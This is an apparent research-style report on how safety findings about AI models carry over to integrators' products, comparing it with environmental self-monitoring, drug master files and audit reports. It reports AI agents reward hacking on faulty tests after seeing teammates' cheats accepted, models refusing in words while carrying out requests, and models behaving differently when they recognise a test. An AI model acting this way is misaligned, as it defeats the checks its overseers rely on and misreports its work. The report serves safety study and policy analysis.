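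A model can even refuse in words while carrying out the request. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) observed this in all six models they tested, and they still found 219 cases when system prompts stressed safety. An integrator therefore has to check the log of actions as well as the text, and it can also withhold permissions. If the chemistry company added a grading feature, it could let the assistant read laboratory reports but have a teacher enter the grades.

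### Further training

In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning (further training) on entirely harmless examples could weaken a model's refusals. The models they used are obsolete, but the effect persists in newer ones. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports on 138 versions of eight open models, produced by fine-tuning on five ordinary datasets. Compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of these versions.

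Training on broad collections of instructions and answers usually weakened refusals, while training on maths problems and medical exam questions mostly did not. Llama 3.1 explained how to plan a bank robbery after training on 1,600 examples from one instruction collection, but still refused after the same number of maths problems. Maths problems did weaken refusals in one of the eight models, however, and repeating a run with a different random seed could change harmful compliance by up to 26 points. A good result from one training run may not hold for the next, so an integrator has to test the exact version it will sell.

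Cao and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on each original model's internal activity and applied it unchanged to the new versions. Using activity at the end of the user's request, the classifier could still separate harmful requests from harmless ones in all 138 new versions. The separation shrank only at the point just before the answer began. This suggests that the new versions still detected harmful requests but refused them less often.

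Training on a specialist subject has had mixed effects on safety. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), medical training lowered one model's safety score from 5.60 to 4.50 and a larger model's from 6.40 to 4.85. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that one medical model was consistently safer than the model it was trained from, while several others were less safe. If the chemistry company trained its assistant on past student questions and helpful replies, the data would probably be more like the riskier instruction collections than like exam questions.

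### Other models and other users

Some products have several models pass work to one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems with a faulty test that honest code could not pass. Agents running GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 4% of the time when they saw only honest work from teammates and 94% of the time when they saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. With an AI reviewer that rejected nearly every cheat, the rate fell to 34% among agents who saw a cheat rejected. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, so the size of the problem depends heavily on the model.

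Programming tests are a narrow setting, but *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) found a similar pattern in consultancy and software tasks. Groups of agents did better than single agents on business goals and worse on ethics.

There is less direct evidence on what happens when a product reaches a new group of users. The closest measurement varied the people described in the questions rather than the people asking them. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) compared answers to pairs of medical cases that differed in the patient's demographic details. An ordinary Qwen model made biased judgements in 6 of 40 pairs, and a medically trained version did so in 13. With so few pairs, the difference between the models could be due to chance, but both models' answers sometimes depended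 on the patient's demographic details.

Users' skills matter too. The uplift trial by Hong and colleagues tested novices, so it is weak evidence about chemistry students, who have practical training and access to a stocked laboratory.

### Effects that compound

Most of these studies changed one thing at a time. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, argue that the effects of components can also build on one another in what they call a cascade. In their example, an employee tells a workplace support chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed." A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights. An outside AI service then classifies the situation as a mental health crisis, which triggers an intervention plan. A language model writes a reply suited to a crisis, and the company ends up with a formal report about ordinary stress.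 Tests of each component alone might well have found nothing wrong.

The components often belong to different companies, so no one sees the whole chain. A test of the finished product might reveal the unnecessary report without showing which component caused it. The cause matters when someone has to pay, since the developer may blame the integrator's design.

Neumann and Singh's argument is conceptual, with no measurements of their own. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) formally proves that two agents can together reach a forbidden capability that neither can reach alone. This can happen when the capability requires two things at once and each agent has one of them. The proof does not show how common such cases are, but there is at least one real example, the software attack that Trajectory Labs got from Claude Fable 5.1 only with a weaker model's help.

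The cascade argument is a good reason not to rely on component tests alone, but it is a weaker objection to testing the whole product. Six additions that can each be present or absent make 64 combinations, and the chemistry company only has to test the one it sells. Even so, an agent that chooses its own tools can follow many paths within that one product, and the company won't be able to test them all.

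### Evidence at the right level

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, put the problem more generally:

*B* = *f*(*M*, *S*, *C*)

The researchers treat a product's behaviour in use as depending on the model's weights, everything built around them, and the setting, including the users and any human oversight. They imagine two clinics that use the same model. One passes each question directly to the model, while the other makes the model ask about medications and allergies before it gives advice. The two products behave differently, but no test of the model alone could tell them apart. The researchers therefore distinguish evidence about the model, its individual responses, its interactions with users and its deployment. They argue that a claim about a model's alignment should apply only at the level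 where the evidence was collected.

One study examined whether 16 public benchmarks cover eight features of interaction with users. None measured whether an AI helps its user check an answer, and only one partly covered whether users can steer how the AI works. A second study compared three models in four set-ups, using 180 transcripts. A prompt designed to help users check answers raised Claude Opus 4.7's score for this from 0.42 to the maximum of 2, but GPT-4o's score stayed at 0.33. An integrator that switches models therefore can't assume that its old system prompt will still work.

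The researchers accept that tests of individual responses are cheaper and easier to compare across companies, but call them a limited proxy. They answer the objection that companies already monitor their products by arguing that clicks and completed tasks don't show whether users can check what they are told.

More seriously, the equation shows only that *S* and *C* can matter, and for some properties they may matter very little. The 16 benchmarks measure things like truthfulness and following instructions, but don't include the dangerous-capability tests in system cards, whose results may carry over better.

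### Results that do carry over

A model that lacks a capability rarely gains it from a prompt, and several of the studies above support a version of this claim. Gupta and Tanwisuth found that the ability to tell unsafe requests from safe ones depended far more on the model than on the prompt. In experiments by Lee and colleagues, GPT-5.2 answered 62% of 50 difficult science questions on its own, 68% in ChemToolAgent and 70% in Biomni. Those two harnesses changed its capability only slightly but raised its rate of harmful answers at least tenfold.

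Comparisons between models can carry over too. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (2025) found that retrieval made models less safe but left their safety ranking mostly the same. In the later tests by Indira Saravanan and Fraser, the same model was the safest of the five with and without documents. But Qwen 2.5 fell from third place to last when the documents contained the answer.

Results about what a model can do therefore seem to carry over to the finished product more reliably than results about what it is willing to do. But even a sound capability result may no longer hold if the integrator supplies what the model lacked. Documents can add missing knowledge and tools can add missing skills, as the debugger did for GPT-4 Turbo in Project Zero's hacking tests. Further training can also add capability at low cost. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* cites research on improvements made after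 a model's main training. Most of the improvements studied raised benchmark scores by more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

A finding that a model lacks a dangerous capability is most useful if the developer's testers had better tools and documents than the product has. If a helpful-only version of the model with expert tools and a literature search still could not plan a chemical weapon, a chemistry assistant built on that model probably can't either. If the testers had no literature search, the result doesn't cover an assistant that has one. Some industries state such limits as conditions of use, but in AI the integrator often has to work them out from the system card. A finding that the model has a dangerous capability carries over more easily, because adding a system prompt doesn't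 remove the capability.

### Why a weak rule can make products less safe

Making a product safe costs money, and the developer and the integrator may each prefer that the other pay. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model this as a game with a regulator, a general-purpose developer and a specialist that adapts the technology. The regulator first sets a minimum safety level for one or both firms. The firms agree on how to share revenue, the developer brings the technology to safety level β₀, and the specialist then raises it to β₁. In the simplest version, the firms' profits are:

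Developer: δ*r*β₁ − *c*₀β₀²

Specialist: (1 − δ)*r*β₁ − *c*₁(β₁ − β₀)²

Here δ is the developer's share of revenue, *r* is the revenue from each unit of safety, and *c*₀ and *c*₁ set the firms' costs. The table gives the results when *r*, *c*₀ and *c*₁ all equal 1 and the firms split revenue equally.

| Rule | Developer's safety level | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
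| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 and specialist 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Under the second rule, the developer spends nothing on safety because it knows the specialist has to reach 0.49 anyway. The specialist does all the safety work for almost no profit, and the product is slightly less safe than it would have been with no rule. With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 that applies only to the specialist lowers safety, by up to about a quarter. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak minimum has this effect however the firms share revenue, as long as each gets some of it. A minimum at or above the unregulated level does not have this effect, though one that is too high would drive the firms out of the market.

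The third rule makes both firms richer and the product twice as safe. The firms could not achieve this with a promise alone, because once the developer had paid for its share of the safety work, the specialist would earn more by doing less than it had agreed.

The proof assumes that safety is a single number, that safer products earn more, that costs rise with the square of the effort, and that the regulator can measure safety and punish any shortfall. Weak rules also backfire in simulations that add performance as a second attribute. The most doubtful assumption is that a specialist can only add safety, since the experiments with tools and fine-tuning show that integrators can easily reduce it by accident. The result is still a useful warning that if a law required only the chemistry company to test for safety, its supplier might test less.

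### Rules for companies that modify models

Because integrators can make a model less safe, there is also a case for regulating them directly. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* considers companies that fine-tune or otherwise modify another company's model, including by building tools around it. Rules for the original developer achieve less if another company can remove the model's safeguards, and a regulator with no power over that company can't step in. A developer might also set up a subsidiary to do training that the rules prohibit the developer from doing itself.

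Rules for companies that modify models face practical objections. Thousands of companies, many of them small, modify models, and they often lack the access needed to find or fix the risks they create. One Microsoft service that allows modifications grew from about 1,000 customer organisations to 18,000 during 2023. Compliance costs could drive small firms out of the market and leave the largest developers with more power. Verified cases of harm from modified models were also scarce in 2025.

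The article therefore recommends starting with voluntary guidance for developers and the companies that modify their models, along with a duty on developers to plan for likely modifications. Regulators would monitor the results before deciding whether to impose duties on the modifying companies. Those duties would apply only if the original model was regulated and the company either had knowingly and significantly weakened the model's safeguards or had other reason to think the risk might be unacceptable. The company would have to register, then show that its changes kept the risk acceptable or that it had added enough protection.

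This order seems sensible, and it avoids putting the first duties on specialists alone, which is the problem case in the three-player model. But a company can accidentally weaken a model's refusals by training it on harmless examples, and it will not find out unless it tests. Even a narrow rule should therefore require a basic refusal test after fine-tuning, which would cost little compared with the tests that developers run.

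### Sorting the chemistry assistant's safety facts

Suppose the chemistry company uses its supplier's model without further training and adds a system prompt, a literature search and each department's procedures. The company can sort what it needs to know as follows.

| Safety fact | Where the result can come from | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model could help with a chemical weapon if its safeguards failed | Adopt from the developer | Holds if the testers' tools and documents were at least as good as the product's |
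| Weaknesses the developer has reported, such as giving practical details about illegal substances | Adopt from the developer | The company should assume they remain until its own tests show otherwise |
| Which of two models is the safer starting point | Adopt as a rough guide | Rankings often survive integration, with exceptions such as Qwen 2.5 |
| Whether the assistant refuses dangerous requests and answers ordinary ones | Test again in the product | Prompts, documents and tools can all change this |
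| How well the assistant resists attackers | Test again, with outside specialists and the developer's permission | Scientific harnesses made GPT-6 Luna easier to attack |
| Whether its advice on everyday hazards is correct | Test again in the product | A department's procedures may be outdated or contradict the model |
| Whether the version supplied is the version tested | No one has produced it | The provider would have to document the link |
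| How much the assistant would help a trained student do serious harm | No one has produced it | It would take an uplift trial with chemistry students and this product |
| Whether the assistant changes the number of laboratory accidents | No one has produced it | It would take records from departments with and without the assistant |

For the tests it repeats, the company should send the same requests to the bare model and to the finished assistant, as Lee and colleagues did. If both give a harmful answer, the company can report the problem to the developer. If only the assistant does, the cause is probably something the company added. The company can remove the prompt, the search and the procedures one at a time to find out which.

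## How do permit regimes check operators who monitor themselves?

Every safety fact the chemistry company can adopt from its supplier comes from the supplier's tests of its own model. Environmental regulators have relied on similar self-reported results for half a century. Sewage works and factories in the United States sample and analyse their own wastewater and send the government the results, even when those results show that they broke the law. They do so under a series of checks, each designed to catch a different kind of error or lie.

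### The steps of a US water permit

The Clean Water Act of 1972 created the National Pollutant Discharge Elimination System (NPDES). Under federal regulations (eCFR), anyone who discharges pollutants into US waters from a "point source", such as a pipe, needs a permit. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issues the permit, or a state does so with the EPA's approval.

The permit sets limits for each outfall, under *Calculating NPDES permit conditions* in the Code of Federal Regulations. An ordinary municipal sewage works, for example, has a limit on biochemical oxygen demand, the oxygen bacteria use in five days while breaking down the waste in a sample. The average may not exceed 30 milligrams per litre over 30 days, or 45 over seven days. Anyone with these averages can tell whether the works complied.

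The permit also sets the type and frequency of sampling so that the results represent the whole discharge (J. J. Keller, *Requirements for recording and reporting of monitoring results*, 2022, a compliance publisher's copy of the rule). The laboratory has to use EPA-approved test methods, so an operator can't choose a method that gives low readings.

An operator cannot keep testing and report only the good results. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Conditions applicable to all permits*, an operator that samples more often than required, using approved methods, must include the extra results in its report. Suppose a plant has a monthly average limit of 30 and takes four samples that measure 28, 31, 40 and 33, for an average of 33. It samples again and gets 24. Replacing the 40 with the 24 would lower the average to 29, within the limit, but the plant must report all five results, which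 average 31.2, so it still fails.

The operator must record who took each sample, where and when, and who analysed it by what method, and keep the records for at least three years. It sends the results to the regulator in regular discharge monitoring reports. A senior official signs each report and certifies that it is true. If a violation may endanger health or the environment, the operator must tell the regulator within 24 hours and explain the cause in writing within five days. If the operator finds a mistake in an old report, it must promptly correct it.

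An honest operator may still report wrong results if its laboratory is incompetent. EPA's *Discharge Monitoring Report-Quality Assurance Study Program* therefore requires larger dischargers, and some smaller ones, to have their laboratories take an annual proficiency test. The laboratory analyses samples whose contents it does not know. An accredited outside provider grades the answers, and the operator must follow up any "Not Acceptable" result, according to EPA's *DMR-QA Study 43* (2023). As of May 2024, 12 states were fully exempt because EPA accepts their own laboratory certification instead.

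Inspectors may enter the site, copy records, examine the monitoring equipment and take their own samples anywhere on it. The EPA also publishes reported results in an online database. People affected by a violation can sue the operator after giving 60 days' notice, unless the government is already suing. Courts generally treat the signed reports as strong evidence against the operator, so a local fishing club can bring a case without taking its own samples. If the EPA notifies a state of a violation and the state doesn't begin enforcement within 30 days, the U.S. Code requires the EPA to act itself.

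| Step | What it catches | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Numeric limit | Excuses that a bad result is good enough | Pollutants that the permit leaves out |
| Prescribed sampling and methods | Convenient timing and methods that read low | An operator that runs the plant differently on sampling days |
| Duty to include extra results | Retesting until the plant passes | Results that nobody records |
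| Signed certification | Managers who avoid asking questions | A signatory whom the staff have deceived |
| Proficiency samples | Laboratories that measure badly | A skilled laboratory that lies, or takes care only with test samples |
| Inspections | False records, faulty meters and badly placed sampling points | Problems that the operator hides between visits |
| Public data and citizen suits | Regulators that ignore reported violations | Violations that nobody reports |

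### Does honesty pay?

US water law punishes a false report with more prison time than the illegal discharge it hides if the discharge was negligent, but with less if it was knowing. The fine may be much smaller in either case. EPA's *Criminal Provisions of Water Pollution* lists a maximum of two years in prison and a $10,000 fine for a first offence of knowingly making a false statement or tampering with a monitor. A negligent illegal discharge carries up to one year and $25,000 a day, and a knowing one up to three years and $50,000 a day.

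How large the penalty for lying has to be depends on the chance of getting caught. Let *P* be what an operator loses by honestly reporting a bad result, *F* the extra penalty for a false report, and *q* the chance that someone discovers the lie. Honesty costs *P*, while lying costs *q*(*P* + *F*) on average. Honesty is cheaper only if

*F* > *P*(1 − *q*)/*q*

*F* has to exceed *P* if half of all lies come to light, and nine times *P* if only one in ten does. The formula treats the operator as a single person who cares only about money, so it leaves out one reason the signature matters. The official who signs can go to prison, and that penalty can't be passed on to shareholders.

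Direct comparisons between operators' discharge reports and inspectors' samples from the same outfalls seem to be rare. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, found that a fine on one American pulp or paper mill cut violations across its state by about two thirds in the following year. But they counted violations mostly from the mills' own reports, so some of the drop could in principle have come from changes in what the mills reported rather than in what they discharged.

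The evidence on air pollution is mixed. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared companies' entries in a US register of toxic emissions with readings from government air monitors and found that some of the reported reductions did not show up in the readings. The register lets companies estimate their emissions, whereas a water permit prescribes measurements. In China, Karplus and colleagues (2018) compared readings from monitors in power-plant chimneys with satellite data after the government tightened its limits. The satellite data broadly supported the reported improvement, except in the regions with the strictest limits, where plants had the most reason to cheat. An experiment in Gujarat, India, offers a cleaner comparison, but it concerned paid auditors rather than the factories' own reports.

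### What a gap costs a power plant

Large coal-fired power plants in the United States have monitors in their chimneys that measure sulphur dioxide every hour. Under the Acid Rain Program, which began in 1995, a plant's operator must give up one tradable allowance for every ton the plant emits. The operator might therefore be tempted to let the monitor break down when emissions are high. The EPA's rules remove much of this temptation by filling each gap in the data with an emissions estimate that rises as the gap gets longer and the monitor's reliability record gets poorer.

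| Share of operating hours with valid data | Length of gap | Sulphur dioxide value the plant must report |
|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Up to 24 hours | Average of the hours just before and after |
| 95% or more | Over 24 hours | That average or the 90th percentile of the last 720 valid hours, whichever is higher |
| 90% to 95% | Up to 8 hours | Average of the hours just before and after |
| 90% to 95% | Over 8 hours | That average or the 95th percentile, whichever is higher |
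| 80% to 90% | Any | Highest value in the last 720 valid hours |
| Below 80% | Any | The highest concentration the plant could potentially produce |

Suppose a plant steadily emits half a ton an hour, its recent peak was 0.8 tons an hour, and its monitor has worked 85% of the time. If the monitor fails for 100 hours, the plant has to report 80 tons instead of 50 and pay for 30 tons it never emitted, even if nobody proves that it switched the monitor off on purpose.

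The rules treat bias in a similar way. Testers compare the monitor with a reference method once or twice a year. If the monitor reads significantly low, the plant has to adjust its later readings upwards, but it can't adjust them downwards if the monitor reads high.

### Southern Water's missing samples

In 2009, England moved responsibility for routine sampling at sewage works from the Environment Agency to the water companies, under a system called operator self-monitoring. The normal frequency is 12 or 24 samples a year (Environment Agency, *Water companies*, 2018). If there was too little water at the sampling point, the company recorded a "no flow" event. The Agency's guidance counted the missing sample as a pass, and the company did not have to come back another day, according to a notice about Southern Water from Ofwat (2019), the industry's economic regulator. A separate sampling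 programme under European law did require companies to reschedule.

Staff at Southern Water, which has more than 4 million customers, circulated lists of when the next samples were due. Before a sample that might fail, they took wastewater away in tankers, pumped it around inside the works, diverted it to storm tanks or turned off the pumping stations that fed the site. The sampler then found nothing to collect. Some employees felt pressure from senior managers to do this.

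Southern later reviewed 584 no-flow events from 2010 to 2017 and rated 99 as having a high probability of being artificial and 71 a medium probability. It had reported that 5 of 298 works failed their permits in 2013–14, but the corrected figure was 11, or 12 if the medium-probability cases count. For 2015–16, when Southern had described its performance as the best in its history, the correction raised the number of failing works from 2 of 293 to 6.

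A random check could easily have missed all 170 suspect events. About 300 works had numeric limits, and if each had at least 12 scheduled samples a year, the suspect events made up no more than about 0.6% of all scheduled samples. An inspector who examined 100 samples at random would have had a better than even chance of finding none of them. Checking only the no-flow events would have worked far better, because 29% of those were suspect.

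Much of the evidence came from Southern's emails. The Environment Agency told Ofwat in December 2016 that it was investigating the company's data, and Ofwat demanded documents in June 2017. While collecting them, Southern searched about 3 million emails and attachments and found staff discussing the practice.

Ofwat calculated that Southern had avoided £75 million in performance penalties, or £91.2 million after allowing for the delay. It considered a further £37.7 million appropriate for the misreporting and other failings, and Southern agreed a £126 million package with Ofwat, nearly all of it paid to customers. In the formula above, *P* is £91.2 million and *F* is £37.7 million, so honesty would have been cheaper only if Southern had expected at least a 71% chance of getting caught. This leaves out criminal penalties, which may matter more to the individuals involved. Reuters' *Former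 Southern Water CEO charged with fraud for ‘manipulating’ wastewater testing* (July 2026) reported that the Environment Agency had charged the former chief executive and three other former employees with conspiracy to defraud. No court has yet decided whether they are guilty.

### England's unfinished reform

Defra's *Coverage of Operator Self Monitoring* (2023), the environment ministry's reply to press criticism, points out that the Environment Agency supplements operators' data with its own measurements and unannounced inspections. But the public has lost trust in self-monitoring, so companies gain little by reporting honestly. Even *Monitoring and operator self monitoring*, from the industry's trade body, Water UK, calls for the system to be abolished.

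In July 2025, a government-commissioned review led by Jon Cunliffe recommended a new water regulator and wider reforms, and the government committed to ending operator self-monitoring. It plans to switch to "open monitoring", which would be more automated and give the public data in nearly real time. When an MP asked for a date, the minister gave none. In her March 2026 answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Water Companies* (2026), she said that "future decisions on ending operator self‑monitoring" will draw partly on a programme to fit water-quality monitors to storm overflows by 2035.

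In November 2026, MPs on the EFRA Committee asked for clear inspection standards and enough verification of companies' data (*Reforming the water sector*, 2026). The government had still not published its promised Water Bill on 2 December, according to an opposition party's press release (Liberal Democrats, *DEFRA Secretary should resign if Govt fails to deliver the Water Bill*). In an answer on the UK Parliament's website the next day, the government still referred to the bill as forthcoming. More than 16 months after the review, companies apparently still take the samples.

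### Tests that people can see coming

A test on a predictable schedule can give misleading results even when the operator doesn't run it. Many of the US government's monitors for airborne particles used to operate one day in six, on a schedule the EPA published in advance. Weather and traffic have no six-day cycle, so pollution should on average have been the same on monitored and unmonitored days. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) compared them using satellite data and found about 1.6% less particle pollution on monitored days. The difference was larger when an area risked breaking the federal standard. Cities also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, so local governments may have helped bring about the temporary improvement.

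Volkswagen installed software in about 11 million cars worldwide that detected when a car was undergoing an official emissions test. Regulators ran these tests on rollers in a laboratory, following a published pattern of speeds. The software monitored the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. When these matched the test, it turned the emission controls fully on. On the road it weakened them, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides.

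Researchers at West Virginia University uncovered the discrepancy by driving cars fitted with portable equipment on ordinary roads. In their 2014 results, one Volkswagen exceeded the limit by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by 5 to 20. The company blamed technical problems for more than a year. It admitted the truth in September 2015 because US regulators had made clear that they would not approve its diesel models for the next year without an explanation. Europe has since added road tests to its approval procedure.

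### Boeing and delegated judgement

A regulator can also let a company's employees approve some of the company's work on the regulator's behalf. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did this with the Boeing 737 MAX. The US transport department's inspector general found that by November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans to Boeing. Two 737 MAX crashes, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killed 346 people.

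In both crashes, a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high, and software called MCAS repeatedly pushed it down. Boeing first designed MCAS for unusual high-speed manoeuvres, but during development it extended the software to low speeds and let it move the tail surface by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, instead of 0.6. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about how MCAS worked, partly because it received the information in fragments.

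Boeing's safety analysis also assumed that pilots would react to a malfunction within about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds and called the result catastrophic. According to a 2020 report by the House of Representatives' transport committee, at least four of the Boeing employees authorised to represent the FAA knew of this finding, and none passed it on to the agency. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the authorised employees who responded said they had perceived undue pressure.

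Sewage works report a concentration, but Boeing had to judge what might go wrong and how people would respond. No standard method could have produced that judgment, and an inspector could not have checked it by taking a sample. The FAA would have needed an independent reviewer who understood the whole design and knew about the late change.

### Applying the conditions to AI

The self-reports that regulators could use all measured a defined quantity by a fixed method, and were backed by retained records, checks the operator could not predict, and penalties high enough to deter lying. Power plants are also subject to a rule that penalizes gaps in their data. AI developers could meet some of these conditions more easily than a sewage works can.

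Record-keeping is the easiest part of a permit regime to apply to AI developers. A developer can keep the exact weights it tested and every prompt and reply, and if it also records the tools and settings, an investigator could rerun the tests years later. Nobody can do that with a wastewater sample, because it spoils and a laboratory has to start the oxygen test within 48 hours. A duty to log every run, and to count extra runs as NPDES does, would stop a developer from trying several versions of a test and publishing only the best score. Some runs are faulty, as OpenAI's first HealthBench runs for Astra were, so a developer would need to be able to exclude a result if it recorded the reason.

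A regulator could run surprise checks on the served model by opening an ordinary customer account and sending test requests without telling the developer, much as the West Virginia researchers drove ordinary cars. This would show whether filters and refusals work as the system card describes. Finding out what the model could do without safeguards would still require a helpful-only version. The model might also recognise the test, even if the developer didn't know about it. The threat of prison can deter engineers from deliberately writing software that cheats, as Volkswagen's did, but a model can learn to behave differently under test without anyone intending it. The closest equivalent to a road test is to send requests copied from real conversations, which GPT-5.2 rarely mistook for tests.

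Penalties are much too small by this formula. Suppose that honestly reporting a bad weapons result would delay a model and cost its developer $50 million, and that a false report has a 10% chance of discovery. The penalty for lying would have to exceed $450 million, but California's maximum is $1 million. Raising *q* would help more than most increases in the fine. At a 50% chance of discovery, the required penalty falls to $50 million. Regulators can also lower *P*. The EPA, for example, often reduces penalties for companies that voluntarily look for violations and report them, though not for violations found through required monitoring.

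An integrator can apply the gap rule itself. If a system card gives a refusal rate for the developer's own website but not for the API, the chemistry company could assume that the API does as badly as the worst comparable model it knows of until the supplier provides a figure. This would sometimes be unfair to a supplier that hadn't run the test, but it gives suppliers a reason to run it. A regulator would also need a list of the values developers must report, because without one a missing value doesn't count as a gap.

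A fixed method is harder to achieve for AI tests, which go out of date as questions leak and elicitation improves. The oxygen test has changed little in decades, and the sewage it measures does not change in response to it. If a regulator fixed the method for AI, scores would be comparable but would soon understate the danger. Letting each developer choose its own method might make scores more realistic, but nobody could compare them. A regulator could require both a standard test that everyone runs and a separate, less predictable one.

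The most serious flaw in the comparison is that no measure equivalent to 30 milligrams per litre exists for the help a model gives to someone making a chemical weapon. Nobody knows how much extra risk corresponds to each additional point on a multiple-choice test. There is also no agreed limit. Developers generally set their own thresholds, so one can report a worrying result without breaking any rule, and two can reach different verdicts on the same score.

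Some AI measurements resemble a discharge limit. A regulator could define a set of harmful requests, require developers to send them through the API every month, and publish the refusal rates along with the rate for ordinary chemistry questions. Like the fishing club, integrators could check the figures themselves, using their own accounts if the developers' terms allowed it. But the chemistry company can already measure most of this for itself. The facts it has to take on trust, such as the model's weapons capability, are more like Boeing's assumption about pilots than the oxygen in a water sample. Checking them will require outsiders with enough access and expertise to question the developer's reasoning.

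## How do other industries rely on a supplier's confidential tests?

Most suppliers' test results are private, unlike the reports from American sewage works, which anyone can look up. A drug maker may never learn how its supplier makes an ingredient, and a bank may never see the formula behind a credit score it pays for. The supplier usually has a legitimate reason for secrecy, because a customer that knew everything could become a competitor. Medicine, outsourcing, banking and car-making each have an established way for buyers to deal with this secrecy, and the chemistry company could borrow from each.

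### Drug master files

A tablet maker often buys the active ingredient from another firm. Before it can sell the tablets in the United States, the FDA wants to know how the supplier makes the ingredient and controls its quality. The supplier can send those details directly to the FDA in a drug master file, which the tablet maker never sees. No law requires the supplier to submit one, but without it the tablet maker may struggle to get approval.

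The FDA's *Drug Master Files* (1989) explains that the agency never approves or disapproves a supplier's file itself. Reviewers read the file only when a customer's application refers to it and the supplier has sent a letter of authorisation naming the customer and the product. They then judge the ingredient as part of that drug, since an ingredient pure enough for a skin cream might not be pure enough for an injection. A supplier therefore can't claim that the FDA has endorsed its ingredient just because it has submitted a file.

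The wording of a supplier's letter of authorization can decide whether the FDA approves a drug. In an invented example from *Letters of Authorization* (Johnson, 2026), a presentation by an FDA supervisor, a supplier's file lists two factories, one of which the FDA has never inspected. The drug maker buys only from the other factory, but the letter refers to the whole file, so the FDA assumes that the drug maker uses both and turns down its application. The supplier amends the letter to name the right factory, and the FDA approves the drug. A similar letter for an AI model would have to name the version and the interface that the test results cover.

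If reviewers find a problem in the file, they send the details only to the supplier. The tablet maker learns only the general subject of the problem and has to wait for the supplier to fix it. This protects the supplier's secrets, but the tablet maker may face a delay without knowing much about the cause.

The tablet maker must also do some testing itself. Under the eCFR's *Testing and approval or rejection of components, drug product containers, and closures*, it must hold each delivery until its quality unit releases it, and run at least one test to confirm that the ingredient is what the label claims. For purity and strength, it can accept the supplier's results if it validates them at suitable intervals. Under the eCFR's rules for dietary supplements, a buyer can rely on a supplier's certificate only if it includes the test methods, the limits and the actual results, so a certificate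 that gives only the word "pass" is not enough.

When a supplier adds, changes or deletes anything in its file, it must notify every authorised customer in writing, according to the regulation as reproduced by FindLaw. The FDA asks for this notice well before the change, so that customers can update their own applications. Suppliers also report all changes once a year, and the FDA can close the file of a supplier that doesn't.

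Even these checks can miss a deliberate fraud. In 2007 and 2008, someone in the Chinese supply chain for heparin, a blood thinner made from pig intestines, mixed in a cheaper chemical that looked like heparin in the standard tests. Those tests had worked well against accidental impurities, but whoever chose the chemical probably picked it because it would pass them. Patients had severe reactions, and the FDA received reports of dozens of deaths. The agency had not inspected the factory that supplied the ingredient because it had confused the site with a similarly named one. Regulators then introduced tests that could distinguish the chemical from heparin.

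The FDA has generally not let makers of biological products, such as vaccines and antibodies, refer to a confidential file for the active substance, according to its *Drug Master Files Guidance for Industry* (2019, still a draft). It expects them to know and control the manufacturing process. Small changes in how a company grows living cells can alter the product in ways that tests of the final substance miss. A 2024 rule kept an exception for some older products.

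A trained AI model seems closer to a vaccine than to aspirin, because testing samples of its output cannot reveal everything it will do. If an AI regulator took the FDA's position on biological products, hardly any integrator could sell a product, because integrators don't control how their suppliers train the models. A confidential file for AI would therefore need a more thorough review than an ordinary ingredient gets. No agency currently lets a developer submit such a file and ask for a judgement on one customer's product.

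### Service-organisation reports

Companies that outsource their payroll or data storage need to know that the provider is careful, but hundreds of customers can't all send auditors to the same data centre. Instead, the provider hires an independent accounting firm to examine its controls, the procedures for preventing and catching mistakes, and write one report for all the customers. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants sets the rules for these System and Organization Controls (SOC) reports. A SOC 1 report covers controls that could affect customers' financial statements. A SOC 2 report covers security and, if the provider chooses, other subjects such as privacy and the service's availability.

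Both audit reports come in two types. Suppose a provider promises to check every three months which of its staff can read customers' data. For a Type 1 report dated 30 June, the auditor considers whether the check is well designed and in place on that day. For a Type 2 report on the year to 30 June, the auditor also tests whether the check worked throughout the year, perhaps by asking for the records of two of the four checks. If one record is missing, the report lists it as an exception, even if the overall opinion is favourable.

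A system card is more like a Type 1 report. It describes tests from around the time of release, so an integrator that reads it six months later learns nothing about how the filters have worked since.

The provider normally shares the report under a confidentiality agreement. Customers get a description of the service, the auditor's opinion and, in a Type 2 report, a list of the tests and their results, but not the auditor's working papers. They learn much more than they would from a certificate, though the provider still chooses and pays the auditor and decides which subjects the report covers.

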